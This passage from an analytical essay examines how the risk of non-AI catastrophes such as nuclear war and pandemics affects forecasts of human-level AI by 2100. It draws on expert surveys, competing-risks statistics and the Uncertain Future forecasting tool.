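| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 15% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 12% | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 15% | 10% | 6% |
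| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 7% | 2% | 5% |

The last column is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. In the experts' rows for 2022, the AI figures come from AI specialists, while the totals come from all the experts. Still, the two LEAP rows are almost equal, as we would expect if the speed of AI progress has little to do with the risk of an ordinary war or a natural pandemic.

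Any event that kills everyone would stop AI research, and some events that kill a tenth of humanity would stop it until 2100. The chance that a cause other than AI stops research for that long should therefore lie between the estimates for extinction and for catastrophe, which are 0.6% and 7% for the superforecasters and 3% and 9% for the 2022 experts. The lower ends are more plausible if humanity would recover within a few decades.

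A survey of nuclear specialists suggests a higher risk of war. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in October 2024 that it had surveyed 151 nuclear experts and superforecasters, and that the median expert gave a nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance by 2045. At a constant rate, that implies about 17% by 2100, four times the 4% from superforecasters in the other survey. The two surveys may define "catastrophe" differently, however, and a terrible war could still leave most of the world's laboratories standing.

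### When AI causes the catastrophe

A catastrophe caused by human-level AI can't lower the probability that human-level AI arrives, because the AI would have to exist first. The estimates above would overstate the chance that a catastrophe prevents human-level AI if they included such cases.

Weaker AI could cause a catastrophe before human-level AI arrives. Someone might use it to design a pathogen, or an army might rely on a system that misreads a radar signal. Answers from the survey after the 2022 tournament can be used to estimate roughly how much of the AI risk is of this kind. The superforecasters who answered gave AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, as Hadshar reports, and they gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by then. Multiplying the two gives a 0.13% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and AI causes extinction by 2100. In the tournament itself, the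 same people gave AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction, which leaves about 0.1 percentage points for cases where AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. The same calculation for the AI experts leaves about 0.8 percentage points of their 2% estimate. Both remainders include cases where AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100 and then causes extinction. Extinction caused by weaker AI therefore looks unlikely in these forecasts, though a lesser catastrophe caused by it is more likely.

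The calculation depends on a strict line between weaker AI and human-level AI. Because HLMI includes physical work, a machine could be far better than any person at hacking or biology and still fall short of it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. If that happened, the systems responsible would probably count as human-level under Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 definition, which covers only cognitive tasks, but they might not count as HLMI. A stricter definition therefore leaves more time for a dangerous AI to arrive before a human-level one.

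Hubinger's figure is also far above the LEAP panel's. Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050, counting catastrophes that don't kill everyone. Optimists quoted by the newspaper replied that people have fixed earlier dangers, such as the Y2K computer bug, as they appeared, and that AI would still need people to build and control things in the physical world. The second reply weakens as robots improve, but it is strongest before HLMI, which is the period that matters here.

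Deaths are also hard to sort by cause. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a virus, some forecasters would count it as an AI catastrophe and others as a pandemic. LEAP panelists who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Subtracting everything labelled "AI" therefore also removes some events that could stop research before human-level AI exists, so the figures in the "other causes" column are probably a little low.

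### What AI researchers answer about extinction

The best-known figures on AI and extinction come from ESPAI. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone was also asked how likely each of several long-run outcomes would be if HLMI existed, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was one of them. Grace and colleagues report these answers from 2023:

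| What respondents judged | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The first two rows contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to picture.

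In the December 2024 wave, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, Portfolio reports, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people answer in round numbers, the median could double as soon as the share giving at least 10%, which had already been 47%, passed one half. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

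A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive can't use either median as the chance that research stops. The general question sets no deadline and doesn't say whether the AI responsible is human-level, while the question about long-run outcomes assumes that HLMI already exists. The general question also includes disempowerment, and AI research might increase if machines took power from people. AI Impacts says nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, but thinks the share may be low because some of them wrote in other outcomes.

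### How far the wording and the respondents move the numbers

The largest effect of wording came from a 2023 test by Karger and colleagues, which gave respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Respondents' probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. The first reply is convincing for ESPAI's median, but it doesn't explain why the other format produced such low probabilities or give any reason to think that 5% is accurate.

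Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk an adapted version of ESPAI's general question. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and the question added the word "unimpeded". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. Their agreement is not independent support for 10%, since the models learned from human-written text, including reports of these surveys.

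Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of existential risk from AI mislead because a probability has no authority without the evidence behind it. They write that if they gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. Their objection is to AI forecasts, but it applies to some degree to every row of the tables above.

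Pandemics have the best historical record to work from. Most of the tournament's teams put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% per year, which would mean 20% to 24% by 2100. Most then lowered their estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. There is no record of human extinction by disease to work from, and the estimates that Williams and the institute collected range from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%.

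Laplace's rule gives no firmer answer for catastrophes as a whole. If no event in the last 2,000 years killed a tenth of humanity within five years, the rule gives such an event a 3.6% chance by 2100 (74 ÷ 2,075). Someone who thinks that nuclear weapons made the older record irrelevant would count only the 81 years since 1945, which gives 47%. The forecasters' estimate of 5% to 9% for causes other than AI is much closer to the lower figure. It rests on the judgement that the lack of a nuclear war over eight decades is due more to deterrence and restraint than to luck.

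## How the no-catastrophe condition changes the probability

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe stops AI research before 2100 and keeps it stopped for the rest of the century, a figure that is probably too high going by the forecasters' estimates. Allowing for this risk would lower a 96% conditional forecast of human-level AI to somewhere above 86%. Multiplying 96% by 0.9 gives 86%, but that ignores the chance that human-level AI is built before the catastrophe happens. For example, a war in 2080 couldn't prevent AI that engineers had built in 2045.

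### Which comes first

Medical statisticians have the same problem. A man who dies of a heart attack can't later die of prostate cancer, so they call heart disease a competing event. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two risks of dying of prostate cancer: the *net* risk, in an imaginary world where nobody dies of anything else first, and the *crude* risk, in the real world, where some people do. A forecast that assumes no catastrophe estimates a net risk, and an unconditional forecast estimates a crude one.

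Let h be the hazard rate for human-level AI and c the hazard rate for a catastrophe that halts research. Assume that both rates are constant and that neither event affects the other.

1. The chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht), and the chance that no catastrophe has happened is e^(−ct).
2. The two are independent, so the chance that neither has happened is the product, e^(−(h+c)t).
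3. For AI to arrive first during a short interval dt, neither event can have happened before it. The chance of this is h e^(−(h+c)t) dt.
4. Adding up all the intervals from now until year T gives

∫₀ᵀ h e^(−(h+c)t) dt = h ÷ (h + c) × (1 − e^(−(h+c)T))

The last factor, 1 − e^(−(h + c)T), is the chance that at least one of the two events happens by year T, and h ÷ (h + c) is the share of those cases in which AI comes first. When c is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−hT), the probability of human-level AI by year T, assuming no catastrophe.

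*Solution to Exercise E2.1* (2021), from a university statistics course, derives the same formula by averaging over every possible date of the rival event. It also notes that the rival's hazard rate doesn't affect h but may greatly change the cumulative probability. Someone who becomes more worried about war therefore has reason to change their forecast of whether AI research will reach human level, but not their estimate of how fast it is progressing.

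If the median date for HLMI is 2042, as in the latest ESPAI wave, it is 16 years away and h is ln 2 ÷ 16, or about 4.3% a year. With a median of 2090, closer to the FAOL date, h is about 1.1% a year. If the chance of catastrophe over the 74 years to 2100 is 10%, c is about 0.14% a year.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI median 2042 | AI median 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives, with catastrophe assumed away | 96.0% | 55.1% |
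| AI arrives before any catastrophe | 93.3% | 52.7% |
| Catastrophe comes first | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Neither happens | 3.6% | 40.4% |

The risk of catastrophe lowers the early forecast by 2.7 percentage points and the late one by 2.4. A catastrophe rarely comes before AI in the early forecast and does so more than twice as often in the late one, but in about two-thirds of those late-forecast cases AI would not have arrived by 2100 anyway. If AI and catastrophe each have a constant rate of arrival, a 10% risk of catastrophe lowers the probability by at most about 3 points, and the reduction is largest when the median forecast for AI is in the mid-2050s.

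Multiplying by 0.9, which gives 86% and 50%, would be right only if the whole risk came before AI had any chance of arriving, for example if there were a 10% chance of a ruinous war next month and no risk afterwards.

Real forecasts don't have constant hazard rates. The 2024 ESPAI curve flattens, reaching about 82% by 2100 instead of 96%. Of those 82 points, 50 fall before 2042 and 32 after it. If the early ones arrive in 2034 on average and the later ones in 2066, the chances of getting that far without a catastrophe are about 99% and 94%:

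50% × 0.99 + 32% × 0.94 ≈ 80%

So the loss on the flatter curve is also about 2 points.

The formula can also be used in reverse to adjust tournament forecasts, which probably allow for catastrophes. The XPT superforecasters gave AGI a 75% chance by 2100, and their answers imply a risk of about 7% of a catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if every such catastrophe stopped research for good, their forecast without one would be only about 77%. The same adjustment raises the LEAP experts' forecast from 80% to about 82%.

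### Two meanings of "no catastrophe"

"Assume no global catastrophe" could mean supposing that nothing halts research, or considering only futures in which no catastrophe happens by 2100. Both readings give the same probability if catastrophes are as likely after AI arrives as before, because excluding the futures with a catastrophe then removes the same proportion of those with AI and those without it.

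When AI itself can cause the catastrophe, the probability depends on how the condition is read. Imagine 1,000 possible futures in which only AI can cause a catastrophe. Human-level AI arrives in 900 of them, and in 180 of those (20%) it then causes one. If the condition means that nothing halts research, the chance of AI is 90%, because every catastrophe happens after AI has arrived. If it means that no catastrophe ever happens, only 820 futures qualify, and AI arrives in 720 of them, or about 88%.

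If we count only futures without a catastrophe, the forecast depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 possible futures contain human-level AI. If half of those 900 ended in catastrophe and none of the other 100 did, the figure would fall from 90% to 82%. Someone certain that human-level AI would destroy civilisation would, oddly, have to answer 0%, even if they were almost certain that engineers would build it within ten years.

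Many people hold milder versions of that view. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), many AI leaders and researchers think that p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, rises with the arrival of AGI. AI could also lower the risk from other causes, for example by speeding up vaccine development. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance without AI and a 5% chance with it, conditioning on no catastrophe would raise the 90% forecast by about half a percentage point.

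Sandberg and Bostrom clearly asked people to suppose that nothing stops research, since their condition was that no global catastrophe "halts progress". The AI Impacts wording is more ambiguous because it doesn't specify how long science must go undisturbed, but this probably matters little. In 2023 the median respondent gave HLMI a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, and leaving out 5% of the futures with HLMI would lower an 82% forecast to 81%.

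### Catastrophes that only delay research

If a catastrophe stopped research for only 20 years and research then resumed at its old pace, a 10% risk of catastrophe would reduce the 2100 probability by about 0.5 percentage points, instead of 2.7, in the forecast with a 2042 median. In the forecast with a 2090 median, the reduction would be about 0.9 points instead of 2.4. The shorter interruption makes less difference to the later forecast because a 20-year delay is more likely to push human-level AI past 2100.

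Delays matter much more for nearer deadlines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be doing nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, including the chances of avoiding "derailment" by war (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%). The combined chance of avoiding all three is 60%, so leaving them out would raise the estimate only to 0.7%. The estimate was low mostly because of doubts about costs, algorithms and factories.

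Multiplying is correct in their case because their 70% is the chance that no war derails AI in a world otherwise on course to have it by 2043, not the chance of peace. A delay of a few years would be enough to derail it. Sanctions after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, one of their examples, could easily delay AI past 2043 without affecting whether it arrives by 2100.

### When the two risks are connected

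Rivalry between great powers probably speeds up AI, because governments fund what they fear their rivals will have, and it also makes war more likely. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the tense one, the AI median is 2036, and in the calm one it is 2060. With catastrophe assumed away, the overall chance of AI by 2100 is 88.6%. The overall risk of a halting catastrophe is 10% in each of these cases:

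| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | AI by 2100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both worlds | 86.2% | 2.5 points |
| 18% in the tense world, 2% in the calm one | 86.5% | 2.1 points |
| 2% in the tense world, 18% in the calm one | 85.7% | 3.0 points |

Rivalry therefore makes the condition matter slightly less, because the wars are concentrated in the world where AI usually arrives first. The last row shows the opposite pattern, which might hold if a failing world economy both slowed research and led to conflict. Each pattern changes the result by less than one point.

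More troublingly, the approach of AI could itself provoke the war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the odds of war to rise substantially as AGI gets close, and ask readers to imagine Russia watching the United States invent it. Russia might expect to soon lose its exports, military power and standing in the world, and attack. Such a war would tend to come just before AI arrived. If there were a 10% chance of one, and it stopped research until after 2100, multiplying by 0.9 would be correct after all, and 96% would become 86%.

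Rivalry also makes it unclear what respondents should imagine when told to assume there is no catastrophe. If the great powers avoid war by settling their disputes, they might spend much less on AI, but if they avoid it by luck, they would keep racing to develop it. Respondents who imagine settled disputes should give later dates than those who imagine continued rivalry, and no survey has told them which to imagine.

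Data couldn't resolve this even if there were any. *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) examines what one can learn from animals exposed to several causes of death. The notes *Heckman and Honoré (1989)* give the general result, which David Cox had also found. For any set of dependent risks, there is a set of independent ones that would produce the same record of what happened first and when. Records of a thousand civilisations, each of which either built human-level AI or collapsed first, therefore wouldn't show how many of the collapsed ones would otherwise have built it.

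*Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions* (Peterson, 1976) gives bounds on how far apart net and crude probabilities can be, however the risks are connected. The lower bound assumes that none of the civilisations stopped by a catastrophe would otherwise have built AI by the deadline, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have. The no-catastrophe condition can therefore raise the probability by at most the chance that a catastrophe comes first. With the condition, the probability must lie between 93.3% and 96.4% for the 2042 median, and between 52.7% and 59.6% for the 2090 median.

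### The Uncertain Future

The Uncertain Future, a web tool, was an early attempt to combine the two risks. The Singularity Institute's staff and collaborators built most of it in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009 (Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, *Uncertain Future*).

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool built because writers on the future of AI tended to tell one vivid story, and people put too much confidence in stories they can easily picture. Users entered a probability distribution for each part of the problem, such as how long Moore's law would last or how likely a nuclear war was, and the tool calculated what those beliefs implied together. Many users found that the future they thought of as normal had less than half of their total probability. Two people who disagreed about AI could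 also compare their entries to find out which part they disagreed about.

The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* lists four groups of questions:

- whether human-level AI is possible in principle
- how long it would take under "business as usual", with no catastrophes and no brain-boosting methods
- what happens if a nuclear or other catastrophe interrupts research
- what happens if brain-boosting methods speed research up

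Users first answered the business-as-usual question, which gives the forecast that assumes no catastrophe. They then estimated the yearly rate of nuclear wars bad enough to set science back worldwide, for 2010 and for 2070. They could start from published estimates, such as Stanford professor Martin Hellman's figure of 1% a year for a war between major nuclear powers. Finally, they did the same for all other disasters.

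*A8 Math*, one of the tool's technical pages, describes how the program turned these entries into a curve. It gave each simulated world a fixed, randomly drawn "disaster-proneness", so a world unusually prone to nuclear war in 2010 was still unusually prone in 2070. This is more realistic than assuming a single known rate, and it shifts some of the risk earlier, because the most dangerous worlds tend to have their catastrophes early. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that the world is so war-prone that it has an 80% chance of a halting catastrophe by 2100, and otherwise no risk. The overall risk is still 10%, but the loss for the 2042 median rises from 2.7 points to 3.7.

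The tool's final step did not answer the question of which comes first. According to *A10 Math*, it combined the chance of a disaster, D, with the chance of AI, A, as

D + A − D × A

This is the chance that at least one of them has happened, which the developers called a disruption of business as usual. With the 10% and 96% used above, it comes to 96.4%, but that figure counts both the worlds that built AI and the worlds where a catastrophe prevented it. To get the unconditional probability of AI, a user would have had to multiply each year's chance of AI by the chance of no disaster before that year, then add up the results.

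The Uncertain Future's documentation is inconsistent about whether the tool ever adjusted its AI curve for catastrophes. The help text in *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* says that catastrophes can amend the curve. But the calculation in *A9 Math* covers only faster research, from genetically selected scientists and other enhancements, and has no term for catastrophes.

The tool also treated AI and disasters as independent. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that this kind of independence is unrealistic, because one piece of news can change several estimates at once. If technology overall moves faster than a user expects, all the user's dates are too late. The developers also let enhanced scientists speed up AI research but not the invention of new dangers, although they could presumably do both.

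### How large the risk would have to be

The constant-rate formula shows how much catastrophe risk it would take to change a forecast substantially:

| Chance of a halting catastrophe by 2100 | AI by 2100, median 2042 | AI by 2100, median 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 55% |
| 10% | 93% | 53% |
| 20% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 87% | 47% |
| 50% | 81% | 42% |
| 75% | 69% | 33% |

The risk of catastrophe would have to be more than one in three to take ten points off either forecast. The highest estimate from the groups of forecasters is the 15% implied by the 2008 Oxford poll for extinction from causes other than AI, which would lower the forecasts to 92% and 51%. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century. If its end also stopped AI research until 2100, the 50% row would apply, and someone with a 2042 median should still put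 the chance of human-level AI above 80%.

Smaller risks matter if they are concentrated in the next few years, or if the approach of AI triggers them. They also matter when a forecast is already near 50%. If the median forecast is 2090, a 21% chance of a halting catastrophe lowers the probability of human-level AI by 2100 to slightly below 50%.
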